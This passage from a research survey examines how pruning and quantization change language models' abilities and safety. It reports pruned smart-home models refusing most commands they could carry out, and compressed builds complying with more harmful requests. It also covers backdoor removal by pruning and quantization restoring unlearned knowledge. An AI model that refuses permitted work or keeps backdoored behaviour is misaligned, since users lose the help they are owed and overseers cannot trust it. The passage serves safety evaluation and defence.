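When the calibration data consisted of books, the model's mathematics performance collapsed at 10% sparsity, while its instruction-following barely suffered. When the data consisted of mathematics problems, the model kept 70–73% of its score on all three tests at 30% sparsity. A gap in the calibration data can evidently destroy a common skill, just as it might destroy a rarely used one such as Welsh.

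*Fragile Knowledge, Robust Instruction-Following* (2025) found that two small Llama 3.2 models lost knowledge before instruction-following when their layers were narrowed by up to 60%. Both were base models that had not been instruction-tuned, so they had much less instruction-following ability to lose.

### Reasoning falls further than knowledge scores

*UniComp* compared pruning, quantization and distillation on the same models. The table shows what percentage of its original score Llama 3.1 8B kept after compression. The knowledge column averages multiple-choice tests of facts and common sense, and the reasoning column averages two mathematics tests and the GPQA-Diamond science test.

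| Compression | Knowledge | Reasoning | Instruction-following |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wanda, 50% pruned | 83.7 | 40.2 | 73.0 |
| SparseGPT, 50% pruned | 85.5 | 47.5 | 88.3 |
| AWQ, 4-bit | 99.8 | 87.4 | 100.0 |
| GPTQ, 4-bit | 99.9 | 81.2 | 89.4 |
| SmoothQuant, 8-bit | 97.2 | 87.6 | 96.5 |
| Distilled, half the layers | 92.3 | 47.0 | 49.4 |
| Distilled, narrower layers | 95.1 | 61.4 | 44.7 |

Reasoning fell further than knowledge with every method. The gap was much smaller in Qwen2.5-7B, where Wanda kept 90% of the knowledge score and 79% of the reasoning score. The researchers also used a multiple-choice exam in 14 languages and found no consistent extra loss in those with little training text.

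They suggest that developers have tuned compression methods to do well on knowledge tests because those are the tests they usually report. Their calibration experiment gives this some support. When the calibration sample consisted of mathematics and reasoning questions, the Llama model pruned with SparseGPT scored 55% on GSM8K instead of 36.9%, still below the original model's 76.8%.

### An order that changes with severity

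Mixture-of-experts models send each token through only a few of their experts. In *You Only Need 2/3 of the Chosen Experts*, Chen, Lai and colleagues (2026) made such models use even fewer experts per token. They deleted nothing, so each model still stored all its knowledge but did less computation on each token.

Qwen3-30B-A3B normally uses eight of its 128 experts for each token. The first two columns of results below show how much of its original score the model kept. The last column shows the knowledge score above what guessing would give, calculated from the four multiple-choice tests.

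| Experts per token | Mathematics and code | Knowledge | Knowledge above guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 100.4% | 97.5% | 95.0% |
| 5 | 98.2% | 94.3% | 88.7% |
| 4 | 92.1% | 89.6% | 79.2% |
| 3 | 73.6% | 80.2% | 60.6% |
| 2 | 13.5% | 60.4% | 21.2% |

In the raw scores, knowledge declines more than mathematics and code at first, but the order reverses at three experts. On eight of the nine models in the main comparison, mathematics and code were the weakest area under the most severe reductions. But a model that guessed every answer would still get about half of Qwen's original knowledge score. After subtracting the score expected from guessing, knowledge retains less than mathematics and code until only two experts remain, when it retains slightly more. Using the score of the nearly useless one-expert version as the floor gives a similar result, with 64% of the knowledge score above that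 floor left at three experts and 29% at two.

### Reasoning models that do not stop

A reasoning model writes a long chain of thought, marks its end and then gives an answer. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *To Reason but Not to Stop*, found that pruning often prevents the model from finishing its chain of thought. They tested a pruned seven-billion-parameter model on difficult mathematics problems that the original had solved. When sparsity rose from 50% to 60%, the share of problems it solved fell from 91.7% to 77.8%. The share of replies that ran past the 16,384-token limit rose from 3.8% to 16.8%, while completed wrong answers rose only from 4.5% to 5.4%.

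At 60% sparsity, about 41% of the unfinished replies already contained the right answer, typically 13% of the way through. The model then went back over its reasoning and often got stuck in a loop. But it could still identify a good place to stop. When the researchers fed it the original model's reasoning up to where the original had stopped, it assigned the end marker a 92% probability. At 70% sparsity, that probability fell to 4%.

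Stopping is hard to classify as a common or rare skill. In training examples thousands of tokens long, the end marker appears only once, but every complete example has one, and the model must produce it to end every reply.

Failure to stop explains only part of the damage. On a harder mathematics test, raising the token limit to 65,536 cut unfinished replies from 42.5% to 12.5% at 50% sparsity, but accuracy hardly changed, so most of the newly finished replies must have been wrong. In a 14-billion-parameter model at 60% sparsity, forcing an answer after a set number of tokens raised average accuracy on three tests from 44.0% to 45.7%. Adjusting the activations to encourage stopping raised it to 47.1%, still well below the original model's 71.9%.

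### How small errors add up

Long tasks, like the word-for-word recitation described earlier, can fail even when each step is only slightly less reliable. An answer that needs 100 correct steps succeeds 37% of the time if each step is 99% reliable, and 5% of the time if each is 97% reliable. A test of a single step would show a loss of just two percentage points.

This could explain much of the gap in *UniComp*. With Wanda, Llama's score on GSM8K fell from 76.8% to 19.5%. If a typical solution contained 100 tokens that all had to be right, a rise in the error rate per token from about 0.26% to 1.6% would be enough to produce that fall. Chen and colleagues give a similar explanation for their results and add that each mistake becomes part of the text the model reads next, so it can cause further mistakes.

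Ning, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ACE-Compression*, provide data that can test the arithmetic. They measured the share of individual IFEval instructions a model followed and the share of prompts for which it followed every instruction. After they removed two of every four weights from Llama 3.1 8B, the share of instructions followed fell from 82.4% to 52.5%, and the share of prompts fully satisfied fell from 74.7% to 39.4%. They conclude that compression weakens a model's ability to coordinate several requirements. However, if instructions succeed or fail independently, the original scores imply about 1.5 instructions per prompt, and the pruned model should fully satisfy about 38% of prompts. That is close to the measured 39.4%, so the result can be explained without a separate loss of coordination.

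Compounding errors cannot explain every failure. In *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) tested sums such as (7 + 5) − 6 and examined only the first token of the answer. Removing a single layer near the middle of Llama 3.1 8B could substantially reduce accuracy, even though there were no earlier steps in which the model could have made a mistake. When they removed a quarter of the layers and retrained the model on the original's replies, it regained nearly 90% of the original's score on multiple-choice tests but only 63.4% on tasks that required written output.

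The length of the output also matters less than how exact it has to be. In the single-layer experiments, the quality of news summaries mostly held up, probably because a good summary can be worded in many ways. A wrong digit in a calculation is harder to recover from. Chen and colleagues also compared two versions of Qwen3-30B-A3B on four difficult tests. The version trained to reason at length averaged 8,900 tokens per task, compared with 3,700 for the other, yet it kept 5.1 percentage points more of its performance with three experts. Perhaps it used the extra tokens to notice and correct mistakes, which the simple calculation assumes is impossible.

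### What multiple-choice knowledge tests miss

Someone who expects a model to lose rare behaviours first could object that these knowledge scores come from multiple-choice questions, mostly about widely known facts. If so, the scores could stay high even if the model lost much of its rare knowledge.

The multiple-choice format does hide some of the damage. After pruning with Wanda, Llama's score on MMLU fell from 61.4% to 40.6%. It kept 66% of its raw score but only 43% of its score above guessing. The reasoning average has the same problem because it includes GPQA-Diamond, where the pruned model scored 23.3%. This is below the 25% expected from guessing, but it still counted as keeping 70% of the original score. On the two mathematics tests, which require written answers, the model kept about 25% of its original score. Correcting for guessing considerably narrows the gap between knowledge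 and mathematics but does not remove it.

Guessing cannot explain the distilled models' scores. The model with half the layers scored 60.9% on MMLU, nearly the same as the original, but only 30.0% on GSM8K. It trained on about 94 billion tokens during distillation, which could have restored common facts more easily than step-by-step mathematics.

Tests that require written answers present other difficulties. When Chen and colleagues tested Qwen3-30B-A3B on MMLU-Pro, a harder exam for which the model writes out its reasoning, the score fell from 74.2% to 22.1% with two experts. That is a much larger relative loss than on the multiple-choice knowledge tests, but the exam also demands more reasoning. Strict marking can also exaggerate a loss. Ning and colleagues marked GSM8K answers twice, first accepting only a number in the expected format, then accepting a number elsewhere in the reply. Compressing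 Qwen2.5-7B to 4 bits with GPTQ lowered the strict score from 33.5% to 16.9%, but the lenient score only from 76.0% to 72.3%.

There is also some evidence that compression causes hidden losses of rare knowledge. Ning and colleagues found that most compressed models kept more of their score on a broad Chinese exam than on questions about particular people and characters, which the researchers treat as long-tail knowledge. The gap was modest after quantization and wider after pruning. They did not measure how often these subjects appeared in the training data, but the result agrees with the earlier open-ended tests, in which models lost obscure facts most easily.

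The objection is right that a high knowledge score is little evidence that a model has kept rare facts. But the pruned Llama lost three-quarters of its score on school mathematics, whether or not it lost those facts early. To find out whether rare facts or mathematical skill went first, researchers would need to give the same builds both open-ended questions about facts of known frequency and mathematics problems of different lengths.

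### Rarity compared with other predictors

Rarity seems most useful for predicting losses among similar items, such as which words a small quantized model can no longer define. It is much less useful for comparing a fact with a calculation, because the two tasks differ in how many steps have to be right and how many wrong answers are possible. Both tasks depend on margin, the gap between the model's scores for the right choice and the best wrong one. Recalling a fact may involve one close choice, while a long calculation has many steps where a small disturbance can change the result. The answer format also affects how much of the damage a test detects.

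Smart-home commands allow a closer comparison because each short command combines common and specific parts. Zhang, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *What Breaks Under Pruning in Smart Homes, and When?*, pruned Qwen models and then fine-tuned them to control household devices. To dim a bedroom light to 50, for example, a model has to choose the operation "set", the device, the attribute "brightness" and the value 50. The same few operations and attributes recur across commands, whereas devices and values depend on the home and the request.

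At 50% pruning, accuracy fell by 24.2 points for devices and 21.1 for operations, and by 20.7 points for values and 14.5 for attributes. Operations repeat more than devices, and attributes more than values, so the somewhat smaller losses for operations and attributes fit the rarity hypothesis. But the model also has more devices and values to choose between, which could leave a smaller gap between the right choice and the next best one. A task's original difficulty did not predict how much accuracy it would lose. Before pruning, the model had similarly high accuracy on requests for one simple action and requests that were impossible to carry out, but its accuracy fell faster on the simple ones.

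Accuracy on impossible requests held up partly because the pruned models refused more requests of every kind. Qwen3-4B originally refused 7.7% of the commands it could have carried out. After one method removed half of the model, it refused 80.8% of them, and it still correctly took no action on 99.9% of the impossible ones. Refusals were not rare in this setting, since about 40% of the requests in the main public test set were impossible. A refusal is also much easier to produce than a command, which needs the right device and value.

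## What this means for the safety of compressed models

The pruned smart-home models refused more often than the originals. People who worry about the safety of compressed models usually expect the opposite, for the following reasons:

1. Users seldom call on a model's safety behaviours, such as refusing a dangerous request.
2. Compression removes rarely used behaviours first.
3. The usual test scores don't reveal the loss.
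4. A compressed model may therefore be unsafe even if it scores as well as the original.

The best evidence that compression removes rare things first, such as the loss of rare words' definitions, is about things that are rare in the training data. Most users probably trigger few refusals, but refusals are common in post-training data, so this evidence doesn't support the claim that compression removes them first.

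Direct tests of refusal don't settle whether compressed models lose rarely used behaviours first. Some 4-bit versions refused fewer harmful requests than the original models, but others refused as many or more. Some pruned models also lost common skills, such as school mathematics, though they could still answer most knowledge questions.

The claim about test scores has much better support. Nine of Kadadekar's builds refused far fewer harmful requests, although the quality of their ordinary answers barely fell or even improved. Chen and colleagues' 4-bit AWQ build of Llama-2-7B-Chat complied with more harmful requests than the original, but its score on MT-Bench, which rates conversations out of 10, fell only from 6.65 to 6.51.

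Wee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss*, tuned 4-bit builds of Llama 3.1 8B for four different objectives. One build had the lowest perplexity, another the highest MMLU score, and a third the outputs numerically closest to the original model's. The fourth, tuned to preserve safety, had the highest perplexity but did best of the four on a safety exam.

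If a build can refuse less often while its ordinary scores stay the same, good scores don't show that it is safe, whether or not refusals are rare or fragile. If refusals were both rare and fragile, we would also expect most builds to be less safe than their originals, but the evidence doesn't support that. Developers therefore can't allow for compression by assuming a typical loss of safety, and have to measure each build.

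### Using compression to remove hidden behaviours

If compression did remove rarely used behaviours first, it might also remove unwanted ones, such as backdoors. A backdoor is a behaviour that someone deliberately trains into a model to appear only when an input contains a particular trigger. In *Fine-Pruning*, Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018) tried to remove backdoors from three networks, one each for recognising faces, spoken digits and traffic signs.

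The researchers ran ordinary inputs through each network and recorded the average activity of every neuron in one late layer. They then removed these neurons one by one, starting with the least active. Removing the first neurons had no effect on either ordinary inputs or the backdoor. The next ones responded only to the backdoor's trigger, and after those were gone, further removals began to reduce accuracy on ordinary inputs. The researchers stopped when that accuracy had fallen by about 4%. By then, the backdoor's success rate had dropped from 99% to 0% for faces, from 77% to 13% for speech and from 98% to 35% for traffic signs.

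This is the mechanism of the earlier Welsh example, put to good use.

Pruning fails when a backdoor uses the same neurons as ordinary tasks. In one such face-recognition network, accuracy on ordinary faces had fallen below 23% by the time pruning disabled the backdoor. Liu and colleagues got better results by fine-tuning the pruned networks on clean examples, which changes the shared neurons. The backdoors' success rate then fell to 0% for faces and speech and 37% for traffic signs, with almost no loss of ordinary accuracy. Fine-tuning alone was less reliable. It left the original traffic-sign backdoor working 92% of the time, because fine-tuning hardly changes neurons that the clean examples don't activate.

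Magnitude pruning, which removes the smallest weights, may be a poor way to remove backdoors. Li, Jiang and Yi (2024) studied filters, the groups of weights that detect patterns in an image network, in *Magnitude-based Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense*. Some filters served both the backdoor and ordinary recognition. Most backdoor filters also had larger weights than ordinary filters that mattered equally to normal accuracy, so magnitude pruning could easily leave them in place. Liao and colleagues' proof that rare features have smaller weights doesn't seem to apply here, perhaps because a backdoor can be rarely used but thoroughly trained. Both backdoor studies used image or speech networks, so they are only weak evidence about chat models.

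### Unlearned knowledge that comes back

Compression can even restore knowledge a developer has tried to remove. Unlearning is further training meant to make a model forget particular material, such as private data or a copyrighted book, without retraining it from scratch. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) applied six unlearning methods to models trained on BBC news articles or the Harry Potter novels. With the four methods designed to also protect the model's other knowledge, the models retained an average of 21% of the targeted knowledge at full precision and 83% after 4-bit quantization. Quantizing to 8 bits changed little, and at 4 bits GPTQ and AWQ gave about the same results as plain rounding.

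The 83% figure makes the recovery look larger than it was. One method cut a model's score for reciting the novels from 99.8 to 13.0, and 4-bit rounding raised it to 75.6. Zhang and colleagues count this as 89% retention because they compare it with a 4-bit copy of the original, which scored 85.3. Compared with the full-precision original, retention is 76%. Across all their recitation and knowledge scores for the four methods, retention calculated this way averages roughly 60%.

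The researchers also trained a model without the novels, which shows how much a model can score without studying them. Its 4-bit copy scored 13.6 on recitation, so a rise to 75.6 means the text had come back. The evidence from factual questions about the novels is weaker. The unlearned models scored 32–35 at 4 bits, compared with 24 for the model trained without the novels and 37 for the original.

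Zhang and colleagues attribute the recovery to how little the weights change when an unlearning method protects a model's other knowledge. The original and edited weights often round to the same value. *QUAIL* (2026) gives the same explanation. In the earlier post-training example, an edit of 0.01 left nine in ten weights with the same rounded value. At 8 bits, the permitted values would be less than 0.01 apart, so the same edit would change nearly every rounded weight.

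This can't be the whole explanation, because in the same example the average edit survives rounding. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction*, suggest that forgetting is also unusually sensitive to disturbance. When they moved an unlearned model's weights slightly in random directions, its forgetting broke down much faster than its remaining knowledge did. Rounding noise could therefore undo the forgetting even though the edits survive on average. Prosvirnin and colleagues may have seen a milder version of this when 4-bit rounding partly restored refusals that an edit had removed.

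Wang and colleagues made forgetting more durable by simulating rounding on the most sensitive weights during unlearning and changing only the layers that mattered most for forgetting. With one unlearning method, this cut the 4-bit model's knowledge score for the targeted news articles from 50.1 to 28.3, but its score for material meant to be kept also fell, from 47.7 to 32.8. *KUDA* (2026) describes another method whose forgetting largely survived quantization, with some loss of general ability at 4 bits. Distilling the unlearned model into a fresh network, as Lee and colleagues did, might also help. They tested whether the new network could relearn the material, but not whether quantization would restore it.

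A developer who has removed hazardous knowledge from a full-precision model therefore needs to test for it again in the 4-bit builds.

### How many prompts a safety test needs

The most informative test is to give a compressed build and the original model the same prompts and compare their replies pair by pair. The prompts should include harmless requests that sound dangerous, because a build that refuses harmful requests more often may be refusing all kinds of requests more often, as Kaya's Llama build partly did.

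Suppose a judge labels every reply as a refusal or as compliance. A pair counts as +1 if only the build complied, −1 if only the original did, and 0 if the labels match. The average of these numbers is the shift in the compliance rate, δ. If a share *d* of the labels changes, the numbers have a variance of *d* − δ². To have an 80% chance of detecting the shift at the 5% significance level, a tester needs enough prompts to make it about 2.8 times its standard error (1.96 for the significance level plus 0.84 for the 80% chance). The required number of prompts is therefore

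*n* ≈ 2.8² × (*d* − δ²)/δ²

| Share of labels that change | Prompts to detect a 3-point shift | Prompts to detect a 1-point shift |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 430 | 3,900 |
| 10% | 860 | 7,800 |
| 20% | 1,730 | 15,700 |

The middle row is a reasonable guide, since up to 10.1% of the labels changed in Kaya's 8-bit builds without any clear shift in compliance. Using the same prompts for both versions saves a lot of work, because with different prompts, detecting a 3-point shift from a compliance rate of about 20% takes nearly 3,000 prompts for each version.

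Many published tests are too small to find shifts of this size. Agnihotri and colleagues and Prosvirnin and colleagues each used about 300 prompts. If 10% of the labels change, a test of that size can reliably detect only shifts of about 5 points or more. The formula also assumes that the prompts are independent. Ten rewordings of one request provide less information than ten different requests, so a test built from rewordings needs more prompts.

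A small test can miss a real difference between the two versions, so finding no significant difference doesn't show that they are equivalent. Singh (2026) recommends in *Certifying Compressed Language Models* choosing the largest acceptable difference in advance and then testing whether the true difference is smaller. If 10% of the answers change, Singh's formula requires 687 questions for a margin of ±3 points and 6,183 for ±1 point.

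Those numbers appear to be too low. The procedure has to rule out both a rise and a fall larger than the margin. With that many questions, it has an 80% chance of ruling out each one but only about a 60% chance of ruling out both. To raise the chance of ruling out both to 80%, a tester would need about 950 questions for the wider margin and 8,600 for the narrower one, even if the two versions are equal on average.

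### What publishers report about their builds

Singh also examined 1,707 public comparisons of compressed models with their originals. Accuracy changed by a median of 2.2 percentage points, but a median of 12% of answers switched between right and wrong. In 145 comparisons, both models had the same accuracy, but in 128 of those they got different questions right. In Red Hat's newer builds of Llama 3.1, a median of 4.8% of answers switched, compared with 13.7% in older builds that volunteers had uploaded.

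Singh then audited 16 published claims that a compressed model was as good as its original, or nearly so. They came from research papers, official model pages and software companies' documentation. No source stated in advance how large a difference would be acceptable. None released the answer-by-answer results needed to check its claim, though three released such results for other tasks. Five reported too little to assess. Of the other eleven, ten used enough questions for a margin of ±2 points by Singh's somewhat lenient formula. Missing data was therefore a more common problem than small tests. The claims are not a random sample, so they can't show how common these practices are in general.

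The benchmarks for which Singh calculated sample sizes cover subjects such as mathematics, general knowledge and following instructions, but not the refusal of harmful requests. A publisher could follow all of Singh's recommendations on those benchmarks and still not know whether a build is safe.

A good result for one build may also not apply to another made with the same method. Singh compared 4-bit GPTQ and AWQ builds of four models on two benchmarks, changing only the passages of web text in the calibration sample. In five of the eight comparisons, this changed which method scored higher.

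How a test marks answers can matter even more. Changing the rule for finding the final answer in a reply raised one uncompressed model's GSM8K score from 23.2% to 56.6%, although its replies were identical. A safety test should therefore mark the compressed model and the original in the same way.

### Preserving and repairing refusals

Chen and colleagues developed a way to repair a build after quantization, called Q-resafe. They give the original and the build the same prompts, then train the build to prefer the original's replies to its own. The prompts can be harmless ones. To limit side effects, they change only the weights that most affect the model's output, which they find by multiplying each weight by its gradient, and they update this selection as training continues. They tested the method on a 4-bit build of Llama-2-7B-Chat:

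| Share of weights open to change | Harmful requests complied with | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.2% | – |
| 20% | 13.9% | 0.5 |
| 60% | 1.8% | 1.2 |
| 100% | 1.6% | 2.1 |

Q-resafe worked well only when it could change a large share of the weights. The starting figure of 42.2% matches that of the build made with QLoRA, in which fine-tuning probably caused most of the damage. The experiment therefore doesn't show how well Q-resafe repairs damage from rounding alone.

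For AWQ builds, Chen and colleagues used a version of their method that requires no training and keeps the most important weights at 16 bits. In one setting, the original model complied with 29.8% of harmful requests, the ordinary 4-bit build with 37.1% and the protected build with 30.6%. Keeping those weights at 16 bits uses some of the memory that quantization was meant to save.

Wee and colleagues try to prevent the damage during quantization. They adjust the rotations and scalings that prepare a model for rounding, and choose the settings that minimize

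loss = KL(chat model, build) − 0.75 × KL(base model, build)

KL is the divergence used earlier for distillation, and the base model is the chat model before post-training. The first term makes the build's predictions more like the chat model's, but only for the 500 tokens to which the chat model gives the highest probability at each position. The second makes them less like the base model's for the 500 tokens on which the chat and base models differ most, which should include many of those affected by safety training. The method needs only 128 passages from Wikipedia and no safety data. It took 26 minutes for a seven-billion-parameter model, compared with 22 for the quantization method it builds on.

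With both weights and activations at 4 bits, Llama 3.1 8B scored 60.1 on a multiple-choice safety exam, compared with 57.5 for the best competing method and 62.6 at full precision. For Llama 2 7B and Qwen2 7B, the advantage was less than one point. The Llama 3.1 result may also be inflated, because the researchers tried five values on the same exam and 0.75 was the best. The other four scored 58.1–59.0.

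Kharinaev and colleagues showed that a good score on such an exam doesn't guarantee that a model will refuse. But Wee and colleagues also tested Qwen2 7B on harmful requests, and their build resisted them better than the competing builds did.

In *Q-realign*, Tan, Song and colleagues (2026) use quantization to restore safety that a model lost during fine-tuning. For each layer of the original chat model, they train a simple classifier to distinguish activations on harmful prompts from those on harmless ones. They then quantize the fine-tuned model to 8 bits, choosing settings that keep its activations on harmless prompts the same and move those on harmful prompts further to the harmful side of the classifier's boundary. This makes it easier for the model to tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

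Tan and colleagues tested the method on five fine-tuned versions of Llama-2-7B-Chat, four of which had some harmful examples in their training data. The average harmful score fell from 37.3% to 7.6%, while average accuracy on the MMLU exam fell only from 47.9% to 47.2%. The repair took about 40 minutes on one consumer graphics card. But they did not start with a model that quantization had made less safe, so the experiment shows only that quantization can repair damage from fine-tuning.

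The main results for these three methods don't include a count of unnecessary refusals, so some of the improvement could come from models that refuse too much. The largest model in any of the three studies had 13 billion parameters. Someone choosing among existing builds may find it easier to switch to another format than to repair a build. One option is a Q4_K_M build, a format that held up well in Kadadekar's and Kaya's tests, though any replacement needs testing too.
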